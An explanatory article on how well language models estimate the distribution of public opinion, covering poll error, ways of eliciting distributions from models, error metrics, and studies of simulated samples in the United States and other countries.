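# How accurately language models estimate the distribution of public opinion

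## What it means to estimate a distribution of opinion

A language model is a program that learns from very large amounts of text to predict what text comes next. Researchers, polling firms and marketing companies now use such models to estimate public opinion. They give the model a survey question and work out from its output what percentage of a population would choose each answer. The practice goes by names such as "silicon sampling" and "synthetic polling". Its main attraction is its low cost. A model can fill in a questionnaire in minutes. Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026) point out in *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* that polls of real people have become more expensive and riskier as fewer people respond.

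Estimating a distribution of opinion means estimating what share of a population gives each possible answer to a survey question. If 45% of adults support a law, they may support it strongly or mildly, and the disagreement may be between the parties or within them. A model can estimate the 45% correctly and get these details wrong, so its measured accuracy depends on which part of the distribution researchers check and which poll they compare it with.

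### What a poll measures

A poll records the answers that members of a defined population give to one question, in one wording, over a few days. The result for the whole population is called the topline. Pollsters then break it down by age, party, race and so on.

How people are recruited for a poll matters a great deal. In Pew Research Center's *Q&A* of May 2026, Courtney Kennedy, who oversees survey methods there, describes how Pew draws a probability sample. Its staff pick addresses at random from a list of all US home addresses and write to them by post, so nobody can volunteer. An opt-in panel, by contrast, is made up of people who signed themselves up, for instance after seeing an advertisement that promised a reward for taking surveys.

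Random selection lets statisticians calculate how far a poll's result is likely to differ from the true figure by chance. Opt-in polls don't select respondents at random, so they depend more heavily on weighting, which counts some respondents more than others so that the sample matches the population on traits such as age and education. This can work well enough for overall results, and Kennedy acknowledges that opt-in and probability polls may give similar figures for, say, presidential approval among all adults. But opt-in polls do worse on young adults and on rare behaviours or beliefs, such as support for political violence.

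Much of the trouble with opt-in polls comes from people who click through surveys for the money. *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) reports on an opt-in survey of 11,114 American adults in which 10% said they had visited the International Space Station. In an earlier Pew comparison, 8% of opt-in respondents answered yes to at least ten of sixteen yes/no questions, many of them about uncommon traits. The figure was 15% among those who gave their age as 18 to 29, and between 1% and 2% in probability panels. A researcher who scores a model against an opt-in poll of young adults may therefore mistake noise in the poll for model error.

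### Error in the yardstick

Good probability polls have errors too. The best understood is sampling error, which comes from chance in who is selected. Pew Research Center's *The American Trends Panel survey methodology* (2026) gives a margin of plus or minus 1.8 percentage points for the full sample of 3,488 people in a June 2026 survey. The margin roughly doubles for a group that makes up a quarter of the respondents, and for the difference between two halves of the sample. Polls are therefore a less precise benchmark for a model's estimate of a group gap, meaning the difference between two groups' answers, than for its estimate of the topline.

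Non-response is harder to quantify. In the same June survey, 86% of the panel members Pew approached took part, but the cumulative response rate was 3% once Pew counted everyone who had declined to join the panel or had since left it. Weighting corrects for differences that pollsters can measure, but not for differences within a category, for example if older Republicans who answer surveys hold different views from those who do not.

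Elections give a rare chance to check polls against a full count. *A First Look at Polling Performance in 2026* (Keeter, 2026) found that polls for the November 2026 US midterms got the direction right but understated the Democrats' lead. *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did* (Morris, 2026) puts that lead at about 9 points in late national House polls, against a result heading for about 14. *Polls missed bigger on the midterms than in 2016* (Rothschild, 2026) ranks the error above the notorious one of 2016. *Biggest polling misses of the 2026 midterm elections* (Stevenson, 2026), which uses preliminary counts, found polling averages in individual races that were off by more than nine points. *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* (Verasight) reports that the averages in 14 Senate races had a root mean square error of 6.4 points, a measure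 that gives large misses extra weight.

Comparing these numbers with a model's error on a policy question requires care. They are errors in the margin between two parties, and a 5-point error in the margin is only about 2.5 points on each party's share. Election pollsters also have to guess who will vote. Morris blames most of the 2026 miss on that guess, and thinks the people in most high-quality samples were politically representative. Keeter notes that Democratic supporters were more likely to take surveys, which on its own would have pushed the polls the other way. A poll of all adults on gun law doesn't require a guess about turnout, so it may well be closer to the truth, but there is no vote count to check it against.

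Question wording adds a different kind of error. Answers shift with how specific a question is and with respondents' wish to look good, a limitation that Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) acknowledge in their own benchmark in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*. Mercer observes that inattentive respondents to online surveys also tend to pick options near the top of the list. Because a poll records answers and measures beliefs only indirectly, a model that knew what people privately thought would still be scored as partly wrong when compared with the poll.

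A published poll is also an imperfect test because the model may have been trained on its results, a problem called training-data leakage. Gong and colleagues compared OpenAI's GPT-4o mini with the 2022 Cooperative Election Study, a survey of about 60,000 American adults. The survey data came out in March 2023, and the model's training text runs to October 2023. They thought it unlikely that the training text included results broken down by group, but could not rule it out.

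### Three ways to get a distribution from a model

The most common method imitates a poll. A researcher writes many personas, which are short descriptions of people by traits such as age, party and race, and tells the model to answer as each one. The researcher then counts the answers from this simulated sample. *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* (Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues, 2024) used this method with ChatGPT, asking each persona how warmly it felt towards 11 social and political groups. The average scores came close to those of a large American election survey.

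Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research*, a report for the American association of pollsters, prefer the term "synthetic responses" to "sample", because nobody has sampled anything from a population. The distinction affects how to interpret a margin of error. For 10,000 simulated respondents, the usual formula gives a margin of about one point, but this measures only how much the model's output would vary if someone ran it again, not how far that output is from real opinion.

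Answers in a simulated sample can vary because personas differ from one another and because the model may answer differently when it plays the same persona twice. The second kind of variation is often missing. Gong and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini to answer as a randomly chosen member of a group, such as liberal white women, and repeated each request twenty times. In many cases all twenty answers were identical, which leaves only variation between groups.

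Another method uses the model's token probabilities instead of role-play. A model writes by assigning a probability to each candidate for the next piece of text, or token. If the prompt ends with a question and four lettered options, the researcher can look up the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D" from a single query and treat them as an opinion distribution. But the probability of "A" is the chance that the model writes "A", and nothing in the procedure makes it equal the share of people who would choose A.

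Meister and colleagues told language models the exact probability that a biased coin lands heads, then asked for a flip. The models' token probabilities for heads and tails were far from the odds they had been given. The results were much closer when the models instead wrote out a run of thirty flips or stated the odds.

The remaining method is direct estimation. The researcher asks the model what percentage of a population would choose each option, and the model replies with a list of percentages. This is like asking a well-read person to guess a poll result.

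A model's measured accuracy depends on how researchers obtain its estimates. Meister and colleagues tested several models from 2023 and 2024 on American political questions, questions from surveys in many countries, and people's interest in various books. They scored the estimates by total variation distance, on which 0 means identical distributions and 1 means no overlap. GPT-4 scored 0.23 when asked to estimate the distribution directly, 0.28 when it wrote a run of thirty answers, and 0.55 when the researchers used its raw token probabilities. Giving every option an equal share would have scored 0.36, so GPT-4 beat this baseline with the first two methods but not with the third. Flattening the token probabilities with a statistical adjustment brought GPT-4 to 0.27, but hardly helped Meta's Llama 3.

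Gong and colleagues found a similar ranking on 84 policy questions and 20 demographic groups. The direct estimate was closer to the real distribution than the simulated sample in 77% of the 1,680 combinations of question and group. Many of the exceptions they describe were questions on which nearly everyone in a group agreed. On those questions, a model that gives the same answer twenty times is almost right, while a direct estimate spreads the answers too widely.

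Newer models have since overtaken the ones used in both studies, so the ranking of the methods is more useful than the scores. Simulated samples are still useful despite the ranking, because a direct estimate is a single table of percentages with no individual respondents. A researcher cannot cross-tabulate it with another question afterwards or ask a follow-up question of the people who said no.

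### Four kinds of error

The simplest error is a wrong average, where the model places the population too far to one side. Another is under-dispersion, where the model's answers vary less than those of real people, so the public seems to agree more than it does. The averages in the Bisbee study were good, but Rothschild and colleagues cite it for simulated answers that varied far less than the real ones.

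A model can also put too many answers at the ends of the scale, such as by predicting strong support from people who only somewhat support a policy. And it can exaggerate the differences between groups, such as Democrats and Republicans or young and old people.

An estimate can show too much consensus and too many extreme answers at the same time. Suppose a model predicts that every Democrat strongly favours a policy and every Republican strongly opposes it. Each party is then unanimous, every answer in the population is extreme, and the gap between the parties is as large as the scale allows. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) describes a mixture of this kind in Pew's test, where simulated respondents tended to exaggerate differences between groups and made some answers look nearly universal.

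None of this has to show in the topline. Suppose two groups are the same size, and 70% of one and 40% of the other support a policy, so overall support is 55%. If a model estimates 95% and 10%, its topline is 52.5%, an error of only 2.5 points, which is small for a poll. Yet its estimate is 25 points too high for one group and 30 too low for the other, and the gap between them is 85 points instead of 30. Errors in opposite directions offset each other in the topline because it is a weighted average of the groups, but they add up in the gap.

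| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Topline | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 70% | 40% | 55% | 30 points |
| Model | 95% | 10% | 52.5% | 85 points |

### Measuring the distance

Mean absolute error is the average difference between the model's percentage and the poll's, ignoring whether the model's figure is too high or too low. Some researchers average over all the answer options of a question, while others take one figure per question, such as the share in favour, and average over questions.

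Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences across the options:

TV = ½ × (|p₁ − q₁| + |p₂ − q₂| + … + |pₖ − qₖ|)

Total variation distance is the share of answers that would have to change for the model's distribution to match the public's. On a yes/no question, it equals the mean absolute error, which is the average gap between the two distributions across the options. With more options, the mean absolute error is smaller than the total variation distance, and the same total mismatch gives a smaller average over ten options than over four. A low mean absolute error on a question with many options can therefore occur even when the distributions differ substantially.

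Wasserstein distance, also known as earth mover's distance, takes the order of the options into account. It measures how much of one distribution has to move, and how far along the scale, to match the other. To calculate it, researchers add up the shares from the bottom of the scale, take the absolute difference between the running totals for people and model at each step, and sum those differences. Many then rescale the result, not always in the same way, so figures from different papers may not be comparable.

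The standard deviation measures how widely answers spread around their mean. The model's standard deviation minus the people's is negative when the model's answers vary too little (under-dispersion) and positive when they vary too much. In the comparison by Gong and colleagues, the standard deviation of the simulated samples was on average 0.42 lower than the human one, and that of the direct estimates was 0.04 higher.

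An example shows how these measures differ. People answer a question on a four-point scale from 1 ("strongly oppose") to 4 ("strongly support"), and three hypothetical models estimate the distribution of their answers.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Mean | Standard deviation | Mean absolute error | Total variation | Wasserstein (in steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 20% | 35% | 30% | 15% | 2.40 | 0.97 | | | |
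| Model A | 2% | 78% | 19% | 1% | 2.19 | 0.46 | 21.5 points | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| Model B | 25% | 30% | 28% | 17% | 2.37 | 1.04 | 3.5 points | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Model C | 40% | 15% | 10% | 35% | 2.40 | 1.32 | 20 points | 0.40 | 0.40 |

For model A, the total variation is half of 18 + 43 + 11 + 14, or 43 points. The model put 78% of the public on a single answer, so its standard deviation is less than half the human figure. A researcher who compared only means might still call the result decent, because the model's mean is only 0.21 below the true one on a scale three steps long.

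Model C gets the mean and the share in favour (45%) exactly right, but it puts 75% of people at the two ends of the scale, when the real figure is 35%. Total variation detects this error but doesn't show what kind it is. Models A and C score almost the same on it, even though A overstates how much people agree with one another and C overstates how many hold extreme views. Comparing the standard deviations distinguishes these two errors.

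The standard deviation doesn't reflect where on the scale the answers lie. Reversing the human distribution to 15/30/35/20 leaves it at 0.97, although majority opposition becomes majority support. Total variation doesn't reflect how far answers move along the scale. It is 0.15 whether 15% of people move from "strongly oppose" to "somewhat oppose" or all the way to "strongly support", while the Wasserstein distances are 0.15 and 0.45. However, the Wasserstein distance treats the steps of the scale as equal, and it makes no sense for options without an order, such as a list of parties.

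A model's distance from the truth can be judged against two baselines, an equal split and a random sample of real answers. In this example, an equal split of 25% on each option has a total variation of 0.15, so models A and C both do worse than a guess made with no knowledge of opinion. Even real answers differ from the full distribution by chance. Meister and colleagues drew thirty answers at random from the true distributions and still got an average distance of 0.115. In the example, a random sample of 100 people would typically be about 0.07 from the truth, about the same as model B. If the poll behind the human figures had only 100 respondents in the relevant group, nobody could tell model B from a perfect model.

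None of these measures captures gaps between groups when researchers apply them only to the whole population. In the two-group example, even the overall standard deviation is 0.50 for both the people and the model. The model's error appears when researchers score each group separately or calculate how much of the variation in answers group membership explains. Group membership explains about 9% of the variation among the people and about 72% in the model's version.

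*When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) applies a measure of this second type to real survey data. Political views explain about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to about 67% of the variation in the simulated answers. In a test of how a company might choose which group to target, the models made the gaps between groups two to four times as large, even though their distributions for the whole population were reasonable.

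The distortion does not always go in that direction. Morris, Leff and Enns (2026), in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, report a topline error of 6.6 points, but errors of 13.8 points for Democrats, 11.7 for Republicans and 10.4 for independents. In their study, the model pulled every group towards an even split.

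## Simulated American samples compared with polls

The most direct test of a simulated sample is to give it the questions from a real poll and compare the percentages. For a fair comparison, the simulated respondents need the same mix of ages, races and parties as the real ones, so researchers often create one simulated person from the profile of each poll respondent. Any difference in the results then comes from the answers rather than from who is in the sample.

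### The first comparisons

*Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method that later studies followed. It took respondents from the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey of voters, and turned each person's age, race, party, ideology and other traits into a short first-person description. GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, then completed a sentence about how that person had voted for president. Its predictions agreed closely with what respondents had reported for 2012, 2016 and 2020. The 2020 result is the most informative because GPT-3's training text ended before that election and so contained no reports of how people voted.

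In another respect, the task was easy because the descriptions included party and ideology, and most Americans vote for the party they identify with. Guessing that each person voted for their own party would have matched most of the votes without a language model. GPT-3 did much worse on people who leaned towards neither party, whose votes can't be guessed this way.

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) examined the opinions that models express without an assigned persona. It gave several models questions from Pew's surveys, treated their token probabilities as an opinion distribution, and compared this with the answers of many American demographic groups. None of the models closely matched the public as a whole. Those that companies had trained further on human ratings leaned towards the views of liberal and well-educated people, and one of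 them put almost all its probability on approving of President Biden. Telling a model which group to speak for moved its answers only part of the way towards that group's. Answers given under a persona can therefore still partly reflect the model's default opinions.

Bisbee and colleagues took their personas from the 2016 and 2020 waves of the same election survey that Argyle's team had used. They asked about warmth towards various groups, which is harder to predict than vote choice because party alone doesn't determine the answers. They found that the simulated answers varied too little, that small changes in the wording of the prompt altered their distribution, and that the same prompt gave significantly different results over a three-month period. A company can change a commercial model without changing its name, so a shift in a simulated poll may reflect a change in the model rather than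 in public opinion.

### Pew's digital twins

In *Silicon Samples and Synthetic Surveys* (Smith, 2026), Pew Research Center tested whether AI-generated answers could duplicate the results of high-quality polls. Its researchers used digital twins, simulated respondents each built from detailed data on one real person, often that person's answers to earlier surveys. They published their prompts and the full list of variables in the twins' profiles so others can repeat the test.

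Pew's twins estimated public opinion poorly, with the exaggerated group gaps and near-universal answers that Smith reports. The extra detail in a twin ought to help, because a long profile might distinguish two white Republican men of 50 who disagree about abortion, which a short persona cannot do.

Both errors can arise when each twin gives its most likely answer instead of drawing one at random according to the odds. Suppose that everyone in the population, whatever their profile, has a 65% chance of calling some problem serious. About 65% of the twins will call it serious if they draw their answers at random, but all of them will if they give their most likely answer. Now suppose the chance is 60% in one party and 40% in the other. If each twin gives its most likely answer, the simulated parties split 100% to 0%, and the 20-point gap grows to 100 points. Most models vary their answers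 more than this, but the one that Gong and colleagues tested often gave twenty identical answers to the same request.

A richer profile reduces the error from always choosing the likeliest answer only if it largely determines the person's answer. If profiles made an answer 95% likely for some people and 5% likely for others, this method would distort the estimated distribution only slightly. So far, profiles seem to fall well short of that. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) found an average correlation of 0.20 between people's answers and those of the digital twins simulating them.

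Pew's twins were especially error-prone for Republicans and Black adults. Noise in a poll can explain part of the error for a small group. If one respondent in eight is Black, the margin of error for Black adults is nearly three times the margin for the whole sample. But Republicans make up too large a share of any national sample for noise to explain much of the error for them. In the Pew Research Center Q&A, Courtney Kennedy says that in earlier studies, too, AI estimates represented Republican views less well than Democratic ones. One possible cause is the liberal default that Santurkar's team measured. If twins' answers shift from their profiles towards that default, the error is larger for a typical Republican than for a typical Democrat.

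That explanation fits Black adults less well, since most of them vote Democratic. But many Black Democrats hold moderate or conservative views, which a model would miss if it inferred people's opinions from their party.

Pew also examined how its twins expressed certainty and factual knowledge. A language model can correctly answer many factual questions that much of the public can't, so a simulated sample could make the public look far better informed than it is. If 40% of adults can name the party that controls the Senate, 60% of the simulated respondents should answer wrongly or say they aren't sure, and they should be the same kinds of people who do so in a real poll.

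Pew has a stake in the question, since it reports only what real people say in its interviews and questionnaires. Kennedy's main reason for this is that polls exist to give people a voice, which would still apply however much the models improved. Kennedy also allows that AI may in time imitate real answers more accurately. *Why Polling Is Difficult This year* (Bessette Pitney Text, 2026) quotes an article in which Pew's president, Michael Dimock, wrote that more polls without human respondents were appearing before the midterms, and that they "are not reliable substitutes for public opinion".

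### Verasight's matched samples

The company Verasight, which sells surveys of real people, has published a series of tests with detailed error figures. It gains if customers distrust simulated surveys, so its choice of questions, models and prompts needs more scrutiny than a disinterested academic's would.

In the first test, *Synthetic Sampling Report* (Morris, 2025) compared 1,500 real responses with 1,500 simulated ones, weighting both samples identically. The average error ranged from 4 to 23 percentage points, depending on the model. Chance explains little of this error. On a yes/no question, even a simulation that drew answers with exactly the right probabilities would typically differ from a real sample of that size by up to about 1.5 points. An error of 4 points is thus modest, but an error of 23 points could make a clear majority look like a minority.

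Of the five OpenAI models in the original test, GPT-4o mini did best. Verasight later added o3 and GPT-5, which OpenAI had released after the first draft, and both did worse than the older, smaller model. A model's general ability was therefore a poor guide to its accuracy on this task. The best score also overstates how dependable the method would be in use. Morris had the real answers and could see which model came closest. A customer who buys a simulated poll to avoid paying for a real one has to choose a model without that information, and the wrong choice could make the results nearly 20 points less accurate.

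The error depended heavily on the question. According to Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report II*, the simulated samples in the first test came within about 4 points on Donald Trump's approval rating, which pollsters ask about constantly and sharply divides the parties. They did badly on new or less polarised questions. Even on Trump's approval, the average error within subgroups was more than 10 points.

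Morris reports a lower average error of 8 points for demographic subgroups. Part of any subgroup error comes from random noise in the poll itself. If a subgroup has 150 people, even a simulation with exactly the right probabilities would differ from the poll by up to 4 or 5 points on average. Chance therefore leaves a substantial part of the error unexplained, but subgroup figures from a survey of 1,500 people still exaggerate how wrong the model is.

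Verasight then tried to improve on the best setup from the first test by making several changes, including switching to GPT-5 and using more data. The changes did not reliably help, and one estimate on immigration missed by 11.3 points. Estimates can therefore be inaccurate even on a familiar, partisan subject. Public attitudes can also differ greatly between policies on the same subject, and a model that has learned the general division of opinion may apply it to a question where it doesn't hold.

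Morris and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2026 with a digital-twin system called THESEUS. It came within 2.1 points of a real poll on Trump's approval and within 1.8 points on the generic ballot, the standard question about which party people would support for the House of Representatives. Its error reached 12.8 points on more recent or less prominent questions. Using newer models, combining several models and adding live news did not improve the answers, and some of these changes made them worse.

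Increasing the simulated sample from 500 to 5,000 respondents reduced the average error only from 6.8 points to 6.7. If the error had come from chance, ten times as many respondents would have cut it by about two-thirds, to roughly 2 points. Nearly all of the error was therefore systematic, and adding more respondents would not remove it. If a vendor advertises tens of thousands of simulated respondents, that number has almost no bearing on accuracy.

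### Other topics and other types of question

Tests on presidential approval and immigration don't show how accurate simulated samples are on consumer habits, leisure or work, which make up much of the demand for surveys. In December 2025 Verasight invited pollsters and market researchers to submit questions. It asked 2,000 American adults these questions, then had a model predict the same people's answers from their demographic traits. Verasight didn't write the questions itself, which removes one objection to the earlier tests, but it still decided how to run the simulation.

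Morris and Leff (2026), in *Synthetic Sampling Report IV*, conclude that the simulated answers failed to match human patterns on both political and non-political questions. Accuracy varied with the topic and with whether a question allowed a single answer or let people select every option that applied. For select-all questions, Verasight's *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?* compares how often people and the model selected each option, and the model never selected some options that people chose.

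One would expect this from a model that gives typical answers. Suppose 8% of people listen to a certain kind of podcast, spread thinly across ages and regions. For every persona, the most likely answer is no. A model that always chooses the most likely answer will produce an estimate of 0%, while being correct for 92% of individuals. The error on that option is only 8 points, and it almost disappears in an average over many options. But a company deciding whether to advertise on such podcasts would conclude that nobody listens to them.

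The human figures for rare options may also be too high. Verasight lets people sign up on its website to take surveys, and careless respondents on opt-in panels select answers that aren't true of them, as Mercer's space-station question showed. If part of the 8% in such an example came from careless clicking, a model that left the option empty would be less wrong than it seemed. The problem is smaller for options that a quarter or a third of people select.

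### Uncommon groups and stereotypes

Off-the-shelf models become substantially less accurate as groups become less common, although some advocates of simulated samples have hoped that these samples would be most useful for the people pollsters find hardest to reach. Black Republicans are a clear example. A model can estimate the opinions of Republicans and of Black Americans from what is typical of each group, but for Black Republicans those two estimates often conflict, and there is far less text from which to learn how people with both traits answer.

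Even a large error in a small group's simulated answers barely changes the national figure. If a group makes up 1% of the population, an error of 40 points in its answers moves the national figure by 0.4 points. Simulated samples therefore perform worst for the groups where errors are easiest to overlook, and a real poll of ordinary size contains too few members of these groups to detect the problem.

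The studies differ on how models distort the larger groups. Pew's twins exaggerated the differences between groups, while THESEUS pulled each party towards an even split and so made the parties look more alike. Either distortion can leave the topline accurate. Suppose two parties are the same size, and 8% of one and 88% of the other approve of the president, so overall approval is 48%. A model that estimates 22% and 76% gets 49% overall, which is only one point too high, but it shrinks the gap between the parties from 80 points to 54.

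The disagreement may come from how the systems turn a profile into an answer. Always choosing the most likely answer widens gaps, as in the example of the 60% and 40% chances. A system that spreads its answers out, because it is uncertain or because its designers wanted more variety, tends to narrow them. The questions also matter, because a system has little room to exaggerate a real gap of 80 points between the parties or to shrink one of 5 points. Without a test that gives both systems the same questions, nobody can say how much each explanation contributes. For now, users of simulated samples can expect large errors within groups, but they cannot correct for them by assuming that simulated gaps are always too large or always too small.

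Listing a persona's traits in a different order can change a topline by ten points or more, even when the traits, respondents and question stay the same. Averaging over many orders would make the estimate steadier, but the estimate could still be wrong, and averaging would not show which order came closest to real opinion.

### Why familiar toplines come out best

The most consistent result is that simulated samples are most accurate on familiar questions about the whole population, and least accurate on subgroups and unfamiliar questions. Verasight found this in its first test, with GPT-4o mini, and again in later tests with newer models and fuller profiles. Pew also found that simulated samples do worse on subgroups. Because the studies used different systems and polls, the pattern is unlikely to come from one team's prompt. Their questions and measures differ too much to combine the results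 into one expected error.

There are two plausible reasons why a model can estimate presidential approval accurately. First, news reports have stated the president's approval rating thousands of times, so a model can reproduce a figure near the usual one without representing the voters behind it. Second, approval depends heavily on party, so a model can work out the overall rating from the number of Democrats and Republicans in the sample and a rough estimate of how each party feels about the president.

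Verasight's category of frequently asked and highly polarised questions can't show whether a model remembers published polls or infers answers from party. A new question that sharply divides the parties would separate the two, because the model could infer the answer but could not have read it. Argyle's result for the 2020 election is evidence of this kind and favours inference, though party predicts the vote almost completely. An old question on which opinion has recently shifted would test for memory, because a model that relied on it would report the earlier figure.

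Accuracy on presidential approval is weaker evidence for the method than it looks. Approval usually changes slowly, so last month's poll is often within 2 or 3 points of this month's. A simulated sample that comes within 2.1 points is therefore about as accurate as last month's poll, which anyone can get for free. A simulated sample is worth using only if it is more accurate than the most recent poll or provides an estimate where no poll exists. In Verasight's 2026 Senate test, simulated samples had an error of 8.3 points, compared with 6.4 for polling averages.

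The results also apply only to simulated respondents. Gong and colleagues got better results on most questions by asking a model directly for percentages. Pew's assessment of its twins and Verasight's figures do not show how well that method would have done on the same polls.

Verasight has a commercial interest in its results and Pew has an institutional one. These interests matter less because Bisbee and colleagues, who are academics, had already reported too little variation and unstable results in 2024, and because Pew compares its twins with the kind of polling least exposed to careless respondents. Findings that rest on a single setup deserve less confidence, especially the ranking of particular models. GPT-4o mini beat GPT-5 in one company's test with one set of prompts, which is weak evidence of how today's models would rank.

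The overall results of American polls are probably easier to simulate than most. Pollsters survey Americans constantly, newspapers print the results in English, and the split between two parties accounts for much of the disagreement. A model has much less information to draw on where polls are rarer, the language isn't English and party is a weaker predictor of opinion.

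## Simulated samples in other countries

*Vox Populi, Vox AI?* (von der Heyde, Haensch and Wenz, 2024) cites an estimate that over half of the content on the internet is in English and less than 5% in German. If models learn public opinion from what people write, they should estimate it less accurately for populations that write less of the text. The people who post online may also differ from those who don't, and a model may apply American patterns of disagreement to countries where opinion is divided differently.

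### Default answers and named countries

In an early test from the AI company Anthropic, *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) built a dataset called GlobalOpinionQA. It holds 2,556 multiple-choice questions and people's answers by country, taken from Pew's international polls and the World Values Survey, an academic project that asks the same questions around the world. The researchers put the questions to one of Anthropic's models and treated its token probabilities as an opinion distribution.

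When the prompt named no country, the model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Even the closest match could be poor. When asked to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, 41% of Americans and 83% of Russians chose the economy, but the model gave that option a probability of about 1%.

The researchers then asked the model how someone from a particular country would respond. Overall, its answers became most similar to those of the named country, but they could overshoot on individual questions. About 31% of Americans and 31% of Russians said that sex between unmarried adults is morally unacceptable. The model's figure was 0.8% by default and 73.9% when the prompt named Russia. A researcher who used these two figures to compare the countries would wrongly report a large difference.

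Translating the questions into Russian, Chinese or Turkish did not align the model's answers with opinion in the countries where those languages are mainly spoken. Its answers in Russian, for example, stayed closer to American, Canadian and some European opinion than to Russian opinion.

### What an alignment score of 0.86 means

Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, compared eight newer models with World Values Survey answers from 66 countries and territories. They used 144 questions and asked for direct estimates rather than simulating respondents. Their alignment score rescales the Wasserstein distance W by its largest possible value, which for a question with N ordered options is N − 1 steps:

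Alignment = average over questions of [1 − W / (N − 1)]

A score of 1 means the distributions are identical, and 0 means that all respondents are at one end of the scale and the model puts them all at the other. GPT-5 had the highest average score, 0.8621, which corresponds to an error of about 14 percentage points on a yes/no question, or 0.4 of a step on a four-point scale.

An average score of 0.86 leaves room for large errors, because scores in this range are easier to reach than they look. In the four-point example from the first section, where people's answers split 20/35/30/15, an equal split across the options scores 0.93. Model C, which put far too many people at the two ends of the scale, scores 0.87. An equal split would score lower on more lopsided questions.

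The 0.8621 average also comes from a prompt that named no country and asked only how humans may respond. GPT-5 gave one distribution per question, and the researchers compared it with the answers from all 66 places. No single distribution can match the answers from both Egypt and the United States, so the average measures how close GPT-5's default distribution is to a typical country's answers, not how well GPT-5 can estimate opinion in a particular country when asked to.

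Scores varied widely between countries. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.897 for the United States and 0.895 for Chile, but 0.788 for Myanmar and 0.786 for Egypt, so it was about twice as far from Egyptian opinion as from American opinion. It was no closer to Chinese opinion than Western models were.

Liu and colleagues add a baseline, the average of the human distributions across countries. This average matched opinion better than DeepSeek-R1's answers did in most countries, including Chile, despite its high score. Chilean opinion lies near the middle of world opinion, so almost any moderate guess comes fairly close to it.

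Naming the country raised GPT-5's score from 0.835 to 0.895 for China and from 0.883 to 0.913 for Germany. Asking in the local language as well added almost nothing for GPT-5, but it raised GPT-4's score for China from 0.825 to 0.872. Across all models, countries and prompts, the local language improved the score in more than 82% of 240 comparisons. This conflicts with the Anthropic result. Liu's team used the survey's own translations, newer models and stated percentages, and any of these could explain the difference.

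### Countries that an average hides

Jian, Mou and colleagues (2026) tested whether models are more accurate for some countries than others in *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation*. They gave nine open models the profiles of 2,420 groups in 59 countries, such as young women in Jordan, and compared the models' token probabilities with World Values Survey answers. The models were generally more accurate for countries with higher incomes, more internet use and better-rated governments. These are correlations, and rich countries have so much in common that the data can't isolate the cause.

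GLM-4-9B was the most accurate model on average, but also one of the more uneven. More than 95% of Iraqis say they trust their family completely, compared with about 60% of Americans, but the model estimated around 40% for both. On more than half of the questions, its simulated Iraqis gave answers closer to those of real Americans than to those of real Iraqis.

Another model, Qwen2.5-72B, got a question about Jordan almost exactly backwards when prompted in English. Asked to choose between freedom and security, 90% of Jordanians chose security and 70% of Americans chose freedom. The English prompt named Jordan, but the model still put 100% on freedom. With an Arabic prompt, it put 79% on security. But Arabic prompts made Llama 3 models less accurate for Arabic-speaking countries, so someone without a local poll can't know whether translating the question will help.

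A single error as large as the one on Jordan barely affects a country's average. By the formula that Liu and colleagues use, the English answer would score 0.10, but if the other 143 questions scored 0.87, the average would still be 0.865. Averaging over dozens of countries similarly hides a badly estimated country, just as an overall American result can hide large errors in subgroups.

### Lopsided questions in Chile

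In *Emulating Public Opinion*, González-Bustamante, Verelst and Cisternas (2025) tested simulated samples against a probability survey of 1,482 Chileans interviewed face to face in August and September 2024. One prompt gave the model a persona with a respondent's region, age, sex, education, class and occupation, and a second prompt added political interest and ideology. Four models answered 16 questions with both prompts, so each respondent was simulated 128 times, for a total of 189,696 simulated profiles.

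The study measures accuracy as the share of individuals whose answer the model got right. Among the questions about trust in institutions, only the one on political parties exceeded 0.90, at 0.940, although the study reports accuracy above 0.90 on these questions. Accuracy reached 0.893 for trust in Congress and, at best, about 0.82 for trust in the courts, television and the government. On the state of the economy, which had five answer options, 13 models scored between 0.44 and 0.55. GPT-4o mini scored even lower on whether democracy is always preferable.

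Three models' scores on political parties are what one would get by ignoring the personas and giving every Chilean the majority view. GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick all had an accuracy of 0.940 and a precision of 0.883. Precision is the share of a model's predictions of an answer that are correct, averaged here over the possible answers and weighted by how common each answer is. If 94% of people give one answer and a model assigns it to everybody, precision is 0.94 for that answer and zero for the rest, so the average is 0.94 × 0.94, or 0.883. The two GPT-4o models' scores on trust in Congress fit the same pattern.

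This strategy fails on divided questions, and measuring accuracy for individuals doesn't reveal the failure. The table compares the strategy with drawing each answer at random according to the true probabilities.

| True split | Method | Individuals correct | Error in the distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 94/6 | Everyone gets the majority answer | 94% | 6 points |
| 94/6 | Answers drawn at the true odds | 89% | About 0 |
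| 50/50 | Everyone gets the same answer | 50% | 50 points |
| 50/50 | Answers drawn at the true odds | 50% | About 0 |

When opinion splits 94/6, predicting the majority answer for everyone gets more individuals right than reproducing the distribution does. The two methods are equally accurate for individuals at 50/50, even though predicting the same answer for everyone makes the public look unanimous. A high score on trust in parties therefore gives almost no information about how a model would do on a question that splits the country.

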